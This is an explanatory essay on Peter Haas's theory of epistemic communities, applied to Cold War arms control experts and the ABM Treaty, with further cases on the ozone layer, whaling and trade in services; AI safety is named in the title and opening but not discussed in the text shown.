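# Epistemic communities: the theory, the Cold War arms control experts, and the question of AI safety

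## What the theory set out to explain, and the Cold War setting

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and a policy aim. Political scientists use the idea to explain how governments form views on problems that few ministers or diplomats understand, from the ozone layer to bank regulation. In the field of security, its best-known application is to American arms control experts and the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences. Researchers who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI are a much newer candidate for the label.

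### The puzzle

In *Introduction*, the essay that gave the theory its standard form, Peter Haas (1992) started from the question of how decision-makers work out their state's interests in a problem when they do not know its technical side. People who discuss the national interest usually assume that a government already knows what it wants and only has to find a way of getting it. That may be close enough to the truth for a border dispute. But a minister who hears that a common industrial gas may be thinning the ozone layer cannot tell which policy serves the country until somebody explains what the layer does and what would stop the damage.

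Haas thought that such cases were multiplying. In 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 850 ministries. By 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500 ministries, and the average per country had risen from about 12 to nearly 18. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. This growth does not prove that specialists decide anything. Haas conceded that most studies of scientists in American policy had found their influence slight and short-lived, and that when experts split into factions, the issue tended to be decided on political grounds.

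On this account, a particular kind of uncertainty gave experts the chance to influence policy. Haas borrowed a definition from Alexander George, a scholar of presidential decision-making, who held that leaders are uncertain when they lack adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge what different courses of action would bring. The lack of general knowledge is the more serious problem. A government can gather missing facts through surveys or spies, but without a theory of how something works, it does not know which facts to look for. Nuclear strategy was an extreme case, since nobody had ever fought a war with nuclear missiles on both sides.

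Realists, who put power first in explaining international relations, answer that states have no government above them, so each must look after its own safety, and what it wants depends largely on its strength relative to the others. In their view, experts may help with the calculations, but a state's interests exist before it consults them. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the leading modern statement of this view.

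Constructivists hold that interests depend on shared understandings. A government may see the same missile shield as a threat, a harmless precaution or a reason to negotiate, depending on the ideas it already holds. *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together* (2022), Adler and Sikkink's memorial essay on one of the founders of constructivism, recounts his comparison between the United States, which dominated much of the world after 1945, and Germany, which would have done so had the Nazis won. Germany would have had comparable power but created a very different order. Ruggie argued that power alone might predict the form of an international order but could not predict its content. A realist can accept the example and still reply that power determines how much influence ideas can have, and much of the dispute over epistemic communities is about the extent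 of that influence.

Haas took a middle position. He held that the world exists independently of what people think, but that people create the categories they use to describe it, and that informed people may come to agree about it in the long run. International pressures and domestic politics constrain governments but leave them "a wide degree of latitude". States pursue power and wealth, and they also try to reduce their uncertainty. Haas also acknowledged that experts who agree with one another may still be wrong. His theory is about their influence, regardless of the quality of their advice.

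### Where the term came from

The phrase "epistemic community" is older than the theory. *Introduction* (Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson 2010), a short genealogy of the concept, traces it to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968. In 1979, Holzner and John Marx defined epistemic communities as "work communities" in which criteria of knowledge come before other interests. They meant people with a common faith in scientific method, and their definition included no policy aim. Haas found this too loose, because people who share that faith can still interpret the same ambiguous data in opposite ways. A group's commitment to scientific method is therefore not enough to predict what it will advise.

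John Ruggie brought the term "epistemic community" into the study of international relations in *International responses to technology* (1975). He took the word "episteme" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and used it for "a dominant way of looking at social reality". He defined an epistemic community as a set of roles that grow up around an episteme. The example he spelled out was a community of officials rather than scientists. These officials represent states abroad and share the maxim that a state enters joint arrangements only when it cannot get what it wants without them. Bureaucratic position, technical training and scientific outlook could produce other such communities.

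Ruggie also reported a tentative finding from a set of non-military cases, including fisheries and oceanography. Scientific and technical outlooks shaped cooperation while an issue was of fairly low political concern, but once higher levels of government became involved, they tended to redefine the issue according to more traditional principles. If this pattern holds generally, experts are about as unlikely to have influence over nuclear weapons as over any issue, so evidence that they did would be especially significant.

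Ruggie did little more with the concept and turned to international regimes, the sets of rules and expectations that groups of states accept. Ernst Haas, his teacher at Berkeley and Peter Haas's father, kept using his own version of it, in which communities submit their beliefs to tests of reality from outside the group. Peter Haas doubted that outsiders could always recognise or apply such tests, and required only that members share tests of their own. Powerbase's *Epistemic community* quotes Ernst Haas as saying, "Actually, my son invented the term," though Holzner and Ruggie had both used it before Peter Haas did.

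Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler then edited the collection that brought the term "epistemic community" into wide use, the Winter 1992 issue of the journal International Organization. Its case studies covered trade in services, whaling, food aid, central banking, the ozone layer and, in Adler's article, nuclear arms control. Haas used the term more concretely than Ruggie had, to mean a usually small group of people whom a researcher could name and follow into government.

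### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

The ideas about nuclear war that Adler's experts promoted are counterintuitive in several places. Deterrence means dissuading an attacker by threatening punishment. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) attacked the belief, held by many people in the 1950s, that a country could deter an attack by matching its enemy's weapons. One outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would remain after the enemy had struck, which strategists came to call a second-strike force.

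Vulnerable forces create a further danger, which the economist Thomas Schelling set out to model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Suppose two governments both want to avoid war, but each could destroy most of the other's weapons by attacking first. One thinks there is a small chance that the other will attack. The other knows this and realizes that its opponent may strike first to avoid being struck. That gives it a new reason to attack first, and its opponent can anticipate this in turn. Schelling examined whether fear could compound in this way between two players who both calculate rationally and understand their predicament.

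This process stops when neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. Crisis stability depends heavily on whether weapons can survive an attack and much less on how many there are.

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, follows the British-based scholar Hedley Bull in defining arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments, including the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin gave it three aims: to make war less likely, to make preparing for war less costly, and to limit the violence if war came. Disarmament talks since 1945 had produced nothing, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to the inspections that Western governments thought essential. The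 arms control writers of about 1958 to 1962 proposed more modest measures, arguing that even enemies could share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. Larsen notes that some disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, attributed much of the recent change in thinking to the attention that surprise attack was getting. He added that a scheme to prevent such an attack was compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it". A government could improve its own military posture by cooperating with its enemy, which might appeal to soldiers.

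Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1960) shows how far arms control could depart from disarmament, using the case of a treaty that limits the number of missiles on each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. Under a limit of 100 each, an all-out attack leaves the victim with about 50, which is too few. Under a limit of 1,000 each, it leaves about 500. The higher limit makes war less likely but would make any war that did break out far worse. Two aims of arms control, preventing war and limiting its damage, conflict here, and the calculation does not settle which should take priority.

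### Why a missile defence can make a first strike more tempting

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming ballistic missiles. The argument against it is that it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so it can be threatening even though it kills no one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that countries A and B each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece. A surprise attack by either would destroy 80 of the other's missiles, leaving 20. Each country's leaders would regard even ten warheads on their cities as a disaster that no victory could justify. A then builds 25 interceptors around its cities, and we assume that each one always hits.

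| What happens | Warheads B fires at A's cities | Landing without a defence | Landing with 25 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fires its whole force first | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| A strikes first and B retaliates | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Without the defence, A faces disaster whether it waits or attacks first, so it has every reason to keep the peace. With the defence, waiting may still mean being hit by 75 warheads, but attacking first means being hit by none. The interceptors are almost useless against a full attack but can stop everything that survives A's first strike. Although the defence slightly reduces the number of warheads A avoids by attacking first, from 80 to 75, it makes the outcome of attacking first bearable.

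B's leaders can make the same calculation. In a crisis, they know that if they wait, they may lose the ability to retaliate, so they have a reason to fire early. If B builds the same defence, both countries are in A's position, and each knows the other is.

B might add missiles instead. To land 20 warheads on A's cities after an attack, it now needs 45 missiles to survive. If A can still destroy four missiles in five, B needs a force of 225. A's 25 interceptors could therefore lead B to add 125 missiles, and A would then have to expand its own force to keep destroying four in five.

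Real interceptors miss, and a cautious leader of A might not stake the country's cities on them. That weakens the argument only somewhat, because planners in B, who have to be sure that their retaliation would work, cannot count on A's interceptors to fail. The location of a defence also matters. Interceptors around B's missile silos, rather than its cities, might save another 15 missiles from A's attack. B would then have 35 to fire back, and A would have less reason to attack.

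### The ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In its preamble, the two governments said that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and would lower the risk of nuclear war. Each side agreed not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles or build a base for such a defence. Each could keep two local systems, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos. Each system had to fit within a radius of 150 kilometres and could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, this distance was meant to keep two local defences from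 growing into a regional one.

Much of the treaty is meant to prevent ways around these limits. The parties agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They also gave up launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide a defence of the interior. Each side would check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites, and would not interfere with the other's. A joint commission would handle questions about compliance.

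A protocol of 3 July 1974 cut each side's permitted sites from two to one. The United States kept its missile field site and gave up the right to defend Washington, while the Soviet Union kept its Moscow site. Either could switch to the other kind of site once. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a page on the website Atomic Archive, reports that President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001 and that the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

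Each side had only local defences, so any attacker would face what Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, calls a devastating retaliatory strike. A companion agreement in 1972 froze long-range missile launchers at roughly equal numbers, which made a disarming first strike even harder.

### Pugwash and Track II

American and Soviet scientists had been discussing such questions outside official channels since the 1950s, most famously at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and began in 1957 when 22 scientists from East and West met in the Nova Scotian village of Pugwash. Participants attend as individuals, and mostly off the record, according to Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash. Track II dialogue is the general name for unofficial policy talks between experts, rather than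 diplomats, from rival countries.

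## Haas's theory of how experts shape state interests

Scientists who meet to discuss missiles, as at Pugwash, are not an epistemic community merely because they are experts and keep in touch. Haas reserved the term for networks of professionals who have recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. The members must also share four things:

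- principled beliefs, the values that give them their reason to act;
- causal beliefs, their views about what produces a problem and what a given policy would do about it;
- standards of validity, the criteria by which they judge whether a claim in their field is sound;
- a policy enterprise, the set of practical problems to which they jointly apply their competence, presumably (Haas added) because they think people will be better off for it.

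An atmospheric chemist in the ozone community, one of Haas's cases, would think that the ozone layer was worth protecting and that chlorine from certain industrial gases was destroying it. The chemist would expect to settle arguments about chlorine's effect with measurements and models of the stratosphere, and would work to have governments regulate the gases. A colleague who accepted all the chemistry but did not care whether governments acted would not be a member of the community.

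Members of an epistemic community need not be scientists. Haas's definition covers anyone with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values, and his cases include economists and administrators. In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that international relations scholars still thought the concept covered only scientists and technicians.

A community may exist within one country or across several. National communities can grow into a transnational one as ideas travel through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. Haas expected a transnational community to have more sustained influence. Its members do not have to meet formally. He took it as strong evidence of such a community if people in different countries worked together on the same policy agenda without a shared material interest.

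### Interest groups, professions and the withdrawal test

Haas used a two-grid figure to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups. The table below combines the grids. "Interests" here means a common policy enterprise, which need not involve money.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
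| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods and much knowledge but don't agree on what policy should achieve. A group of Keynesians working on a definite set of projects could be an epistemic community. Haas held that government agencies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community often take jobs in such agencies, but he expected their convictions to matter more to them than the agency's interests, or even their own careers.

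A trade association can agree on a causal claim, for example that its product is harmless, so the entry for interest groups looks odd at first. But according to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. An interest group would stay and look for another argument.

Haas's example was whaling. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) describes three groups competing for influence over the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling. Whaling industry managers were an economic interest group, environmentalists were a lobbying coalition, and cetologists, the biologists who study whales, were an epistemic community.

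If a new survey found far more whales of some species than anyone had thought, a cetologist who wants to keep the stock at a sustainable level would have to accept that a larger catch would do no harm. A campaigner who thinks killing any whale is wrong would have no reason to change position. The manager would welcome the survey but would have asked for the larger catch anyway.

Peterson found that the cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then, the industry managers had more influence. One reason may be that the cetologists had little to offer. Peterson cites the fisheries expert John Gulland, who recalled that in 1955 virtually nobody was making quantitative studies of whale stocks. The Commission adopted stricter management procedures in 1974. By 1982, when it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, the environmentalists had more influence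 than the scientists. Peterson nevertheless credited the cetologists with narrowing the range of choice throughout, by keeping the heaviest catches out of consideration in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective proposals out of consideration later, although the moratorium was itself highly protective.

Access to government did not guarantee the cetologists influence. Remington Kellogg, a trained cetologist, was the American commissioner from 1949 to 1968, a period that included most of the years when the managers had more influence than the cetologists.

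The case also shows how hard it is to apply the withdrawal test. *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Adler and Haas 2009), the Spanish version of the closing article in the 1992 collection, reports that new models for estimating the largest sustainable catch worsened existing tensions among the cetologists. The community broke up into rival interest groups and smaller epistemic communities. The experts split rather than withdrew, and some apparently ended up in interest groups, which the test was supposed to distinguish from epistemic communities.

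Haas's account of what holds a community together suggests that withdrawal is even less likely. Members give one another moral support for beliefs that may be unpopular, and he wrote that these ties inhibit them from recanting later. He also expected members to argue intensely over new information and arrive at a refined consensus. An outsider may struggle to tell whether a community is properly refining its view or explaining away bad news.

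Haas gave examples of people who put evidence before loyalty. Industry atmospheric scientists stuck to their findings about the ozone layer despite their company's immediate economic needs. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence that the Turin shroud was not Christ's. These people showed integrity, but none had to abandon a causal belief on which their own policy work depended, so the examples do not quite show that the test works.

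Later work on whaling offers more support for the theory as a whole. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes better scientific advice as an important reason the Commission became more conservation-minded. Bailey (2008) argued that the norm against commercial whaling never became firmly established after the moratorium took effect in 1986, partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it. The norm was also ambiguous, so the lack of expert support was not its only weakness. Still, Bailey's account is roughly what one would expect if expert agreement helps policies last.

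### From uncertainty to lasting institutions

Haas divided the process by which experts gain influence into uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty alone does not lead ministers to consult experts. Officials often fail to notice how little they understand, and they follow habit until a crisis shows that their usual methods no longer work. Adler and Haas give the examples of bank failures, a dramatic fall in whale catches and the news of a hole in the ozone layer. Experts can also cause such a shock by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers and alarms the public.

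A shock creates an opportunity for experts in two ways. Leaders in an unfamiliar situation may not know who their allies are or which course would help them stay in power, so ordinary political calculation gives them little guidance. Government departments may also find that their standing procedures no longer work.

Scholars disagree about how leaders use expert advice. Some of Haas's contributors, drawing on organisation theory, assumed that leaders would look for credible technical advice and defer to it, while others, drawing on the study of politics, assumed that leaders would accept only advice that served ends they already had. Haas accepted that both could happen, but he pointed out that leaders may be unsure what their political interests require, and that experts whom a government brings in for political reasons may steer policy towards goals that nobody in the government had in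 mind.

Haas listed four things that experts can do for decision makers at this stage:

- explain cause and effect and the probable results of different policies, sometimes including who would gain and who would lose;
- trace the links between one issue and others, so that a remedy for one problem does not create another;
- help a state, or a faction within it, to work out where its interests lie;
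- help to formulate the policy itself.

That last service can mean introducing an option that no politician had considered, or supplying respectable reasons for something a minister has already decided to do. Taking advice also gives the minister someone to share the blame if the policy fails.

A realist can accept most of this list, but the claim that experts help a state discover its interests is contentious. Trade in services is probably the clearest example of their doing so. In *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination* (1992), which Haas edited, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaidis study how banking, telecommunications and similar services came onto the trade negotiating agenda. When the question first arose, most governments did not understand it or know whether an agreement would benefit them, and their existing interests seemed to favour keeping these markets closed.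 A group of specialists persuaded them that international transactions in services had enough in common with trade in goods to count as trade.

This classification had large consequences. Adler and Haas explain that once governments thought of services as trade, the subject fell to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty framework for lowering trade barriers. They thought the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development would have produced more regulation and less opening of markets. Drake and Nicolaidis argued that once governments understood their interests and domestic groups had mobilised, power and bargaining influenced governments' choices more than the experts' continuing advice did.

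Experts need their interpretation to reach people who can act on it, so they seek posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Haas called them "cognitive baggage handlers" and gatekeepers because they carry ideas into institutions and help decide which other ideas get in. According to Adler and Haas, most of the communities in the 1992 studies had fewer than 35 people, and sometimes many fewer.

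Experts who win influence in only one state, Adler and Haas wrote, have no more influence abroad than that state has over others. A community that is influential only in a small country may change that country's policy and little else. One with members close to several governments can bring those governments' preferences together more directly, even without a planned joint campaign.

Adler and Haas compared the process to evolution. Experts produce a new idea (innovation), it spreads within and between countries (diffusion), politicians choose it over its rivals (selection), and it becomes part of the way governments work (persistence). Politics has the most influence at the selection stage. In the cases they reviewed, ideas close to the mainstream did best. When officials already knew a subject well, they tended to pick experts whose views suited their existing plans. Ideas also did better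 when circumstances had made them cheap to adopt, as when whaling was already in decline and when manufacturers could foresee substitutes for the gases that damaged ozone. This makes the experts' contribution harder to measure, since a government may follow their advice mainly because it no longer costs much.

To explain why policies persist, Adler and Haas compare them to the bones of birds. Once a species has a skeleton adapted to flight, its later evolution starts from there. Similarly, an institution built on one interpretation of a problem keeps shaping policy through habit after the experts have left. But officials pay less attention to a community once it loses its internal consensus, and Adler and Haas describe the World Bank shifting abruptly from infrastructure to poverty relief to export-led growth as new groups of experts arrived.

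### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in the journal Nature that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and by June 1990, 93 countries had agreed to ban them.

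*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) argued that a transnational epistemic community influenced the timing and strictness of controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its members gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two had acted, other governments and firms had reasons to follow, whatever they thought of the science.

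Ministers could hardly have worked out the danger for themselves. The models projected ozone levels a century ahead, typically represented up to about 150 chemical and light-driven reactions, and were extremely sensitive to assumptions. In one comparison that Haas cites, the projected effects on public health were 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

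The order of events supports him to some extent. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the Antarctic losses was beyond serious dispute. The following month, Michael McElroy, a Harvard atmospheric scientist, told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible. Governments had therefore acted on an interpretation of incomplete evidence, as the theory predicts. DuPont's decision soon afterwards to leave the business, valued at $600 million in a New York Times headline, is also hard to explain by short-term profit, although the prospect of selling substitutes must have made leaving easier.

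Membership is a weaker point in the argument. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists Rowland, Molina, Farman and McElroy, but also two senior US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the latter a leading American negotiator on ozone. If the people who made American policy belonged to the community, its influence over that policy is partly a matter of definition. A more demanding test would determine whether the scientists had persuaded these officials or the officials had found scientists who agreed with them.

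The ozone case has a great advantage over nuclear strategy because people outside the community could check its causal beliefs without relying on its members' word. Instruments can measure the ozone layer, and governments can count how much CFC their factories make.

### Agreement and truth

Haas took a middle position between realists and constructivists, which he called "limited constructivist". It rests on a consensus theory of truth. The more familiar correspondence theory holds that a claim is true if it matches the world. Haas thought that nobody can step outside their own concepts to confirm such a match, so his theory does not require that check. He worked instead with what informed people accept at a given time, after applying their own tests. In his words, knowledge is "only accepted belief, not correct belief".

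A shared false belief can do serious harm, even when people expect it to serve the common good. Haas's example was the "cult of the offensive", Stephen Van Evera's name for the belief before 1914 that attackers would have the advantage. He also mentioned Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity the Soviet state backed. Haas used Lysenko's case to argue that social pressures eventually end such episodes. But Lysenko's influence over Soviet biology lasted about three decades, and a correction that slow could come too late if the subject is dangerous.

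Twelve years later, in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), Haas returned to the question of when governments use what experts know. He wrote that usable knowledge must be credible (its users believe it is accurate), legitimate (they regard the process that produced it as fair) and salient (it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time). He thought scientists would have more influence if they reached agreement at some distance from politics, with independent selection and funding, and only then took their results to policymakers.

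This is somewhat at odds with Haas's 1992 theory, in which experts gain influence by taking posts inside government. A scientist who has helped write a policy will find it harder to convince its opponents that the underlying research was independent. The two accounts may be compatible if a community forms its views before entering government, but experts cannot always choose the order.

### How to show that experts made a difference

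Haas described his research method as "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, for example by looking for respected experts whose names recur on delegation lists or who drafted background papers for diplomats. The researcher then reads their early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures to learn what they believed. If the experts use formal models, the researcher can also check whether they rely on the same variables and equations. Finally, the researcher traces what the members did, whom they persuaded and which credible alternatives were dropped as a result.

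Adler and Haas stress that the contributors to the collection established each community's beliefs separately from its actions, and as those beliefs stood before the community became involved in policy. Otherwise the argument would be circular, because the researcher would infer the experts' beliefs from the policy and then use those beliefs to explain it. Haas also wanted researchers to compare countries where a community had been active with countries where it had not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. A convincing study also has to consider other explanations, since a government might have reached the same decision without any experts.

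Haas counted five of the seven groups in the 1992 collection as epistemic communities. The exceptions were the central bankers and the economists who planned the postwar monetary order. Raymond Hopkins's study of food aid describes a modest success. Economists and aid administrators argued that shipping surplus crops to poor countries often reduced local food production and could make hunger worse. Their ideas gained ground over three decades and helped bring about Congress's 1990 changes to the American programme. But the experts accepted that American farmers needed exports, and they concentrated on how to use the aid well rather than on whether it should exist.

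The central bankers Ethan Kapstein studied did not meet the definition of an epistemic community, because they shared a causal belief but had no common policy enterprise. In the early 1980s they agreed that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do. They eventually adopted a common standard for how much capital a bank must hold, which Kapstein attributed to American and British power and the two countries' shared purpose.

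A sceptic might suspect that communities with a strong base in the United States simply carry American preferences abroad. Adler and Haas conceded that the communities' views sometimes overlapped with American preferences, but denied that any community merely voiced them. They cited Miles Kahler's finding that economists and advisers at the International Monetary Fund had taken up unorthodox policies for Peru that ran against American objectives. One counterexample does not rule out the suspicion, particularly as Adler himself saw something hegemonic in the spread of American arms control ideas to Moscow.

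Haas's limiting case was John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped design the postwar monetary system at Bretton Woods in 1944. British and American officials initially disagreed widely. Specialists influenced by John Maynard Keynes moved the talks from trade, which the two sides disputed bitterly, to money, where Keynesian ideas offered a basis for compromise. Keynes, who led the British side, thought it helped that most people found monetary questions boring.

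Ikenberry argued that the balance of power was compatible with several different economic orders, and that the experts help explain why this one emerged. Adler and Haas attribute only the core of the agreement (fixed exchange rates and currencies convertible into dollars backed by gold) to expert consensus. Sheer political strength decided how much support countries in deficit would receive and how much responsibility their creditors would bear. Haas concluded that experts had been able to agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl", and that how far states follow such networks still depends heavily on the international distribution of power.

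## Adler's account of American arms control ideas and the ABM Treaty

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler argued that a group of American experts had created the shared understanding behind the ABM Treaty. Two nuclear powers had never fought a war, so leaders based their expectations on theories and models, which these experts supplied. The American government used the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

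Adler presented this as an evolutionary process, like the one he and Haas drew from the whole 1992 collection, based partly on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of how scientific concepts grow. His version starts a step earlier than their joint account, with variation, meaning the many rival ideas from which the experts formed their own, and it puts selection before diffusion between countries. The US government chose the idea first, and the Soviets encountered it afterwards, partly as an argument among scientists and partly as the position of a rival power.

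The community Adler describes was national, while other papers in the 1992 collection concentrated on experts who worked across borders. His experts were Americans who developed their ideas in the United States, mostly by arguing with other Americans. His claim does not require any Soviet scientist to have been a member.

### Rival ideas about the bomb

Two American books of 1946 drew opposite lessons from Hiroshima. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars and that "from now on, its chief purpose must be to avert them". William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* treated the bomb as a weapon that armies would use. Borden expected each side to aim at military installations and spare the other's cities, because its own were just as exposed. He also foresaw intercontinental missiles and active defences against them. Adler traced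 the two communities that most influenced later American policy to these lines of thought. One wanted to stabilise deterrence, and the other wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Other people wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or put them under a world authority. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, offered to hand American atomic weapons production to an international body if other nations gave up making such weapons. The Soviet government refused. By 1949 the physicist Leo Szilard was calling for "a Truce Not a Peace" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine for scientists who favoured disarmament. In 1956 the magazine published articles titled "Securing Peace Through Military Technology" and "Design for Deterrence".

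Saville Davis, a journalist whom Adler quotes, wrote that American politicians had fallen into the habit of paying lip service to disarmament to avoid offending gentler voters. He thought this hid, for several critical years, the fact that the country's leaders did not want disarmament. Experts who proposed something a government might actually want therefore had little competition.

### Strategists and scientists

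Adler described the arms control community as a collection of factions that shared common ground against their rivals. The main division was between natural scientists and civilian strategists, many of whom were economists.

The strategists were based at RAND. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there of the vulnerability of bombers, and later of missiles, made the subject what the historian Fred Kaplan called a "virtual obsession" among RAND's analysts. Schelling and others brought in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They wrote about nuclear war in a formal, detached and almost apolitical way, which infuriated some readers. The psychologist and mathematician Anatol Rapoport wrote a book, *Strategy and Conscience*, against this approach.

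The scientists came to arms control through weapons work. Many had worked during the war on the Manhattan Project or at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the armed services kept inviting them to summer studies. They did not initially oppose defence. Twenty or more MIT physicists took part in Project Charles, an early study of air defence, which concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start at once.

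Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, said he changed his mind about defence in 1957, when he was staff director of the Gaither study, which President Eisenhower had commissioned on how to protect the population. Its findings convinced him that protection was not really feasible in a global nuclear war, and that no amount of defence would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was ready to match American efforts. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired by James Killian of MIT. Its first 18 members included Wiesner, the physicists Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Eisenhower was receptive to them, and said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

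The two factions wanted different things in the end. Scientists who generally favoured disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while the strategists thought of it as a part of military policy. They could still agree on a good deal:

- the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent their use;
- surprise attack and accident were among the likeliest ways for a war to start;
- both sides would be safer if neither could destroy the other's means of retaliation;
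- the United States therefore had reasons of its own to cooperate with the Soviet Union.

The members agreed enough to work together on policy, and Adler offered the case as evidence of how much coherence an epistemic community needs. They would have agreed less if they had been asked what should follow arms control.

Soldiers found the last point in the list hard to accept. Adler quotes at length the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who explained the reasoning most senior officers found "odd". If vulnerable Soviet forces endanger the United States, perhaps the Air Force should not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps the Army should not defend American cities even if it learns how.

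The historian Benjamin Wilson's recent book *Strange Stability* disputes both the origin of this theory and the independence of the people who held it. He discusses the book in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Wilson found that American strategists were talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they had any theory of stability. He argues that they then applied the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He also argues that the scientists represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, whose interests shaped their arguments. He calls them "R&D elites" because, whatever else they recommended, they always wanted more research on better weapons.

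If Wilson is right, the beginning of Adler's account has to change, because the theory partly grew out of a policy instead of producing one. The later stages could still be correct, because a theory that suited American laboratories could also persuade Soviet leaders, who had no stake in those laboratories' budgets. But Haas expected members of an epistemic community to put their convictions before their employers' interests, and that is very hard to establish when their convictions matched those interests.

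### An "imaginary" science

Adler called nuclear strategy an "imaginary" science because a nuclear exchange has never happened. Strategists in 1960 had evidence from two explosions over Japanese cities and many tests, and had to rely on models, games and analogies for everything else. The Army could test whether an interceptor would hit a missile, but nobody could test whether a president who feared losing his bombers would attack first, and the case for arms control depended heavily on the answer.

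A theory of this kind also helps to create the reality it describes. Whether a missile defence makes war more likely depends partly on how each government interprets it, whereas chlorine destroys ozone whatever ministers believe. In the earlier example of two countries with 100 missiles each, if B's leaders regard A's 25 interceptors as a humane precaution, they feel no pressure to fire early in a crisis. If they have learned the theory of crisis stability, the same interceptors look to them like preparation for a first strike, which gives them a reason to fire early. A's leaders, if they know the theory too, can see that B's leaders have this reason. Once both governments think this way, giving up the defence makes them safer.

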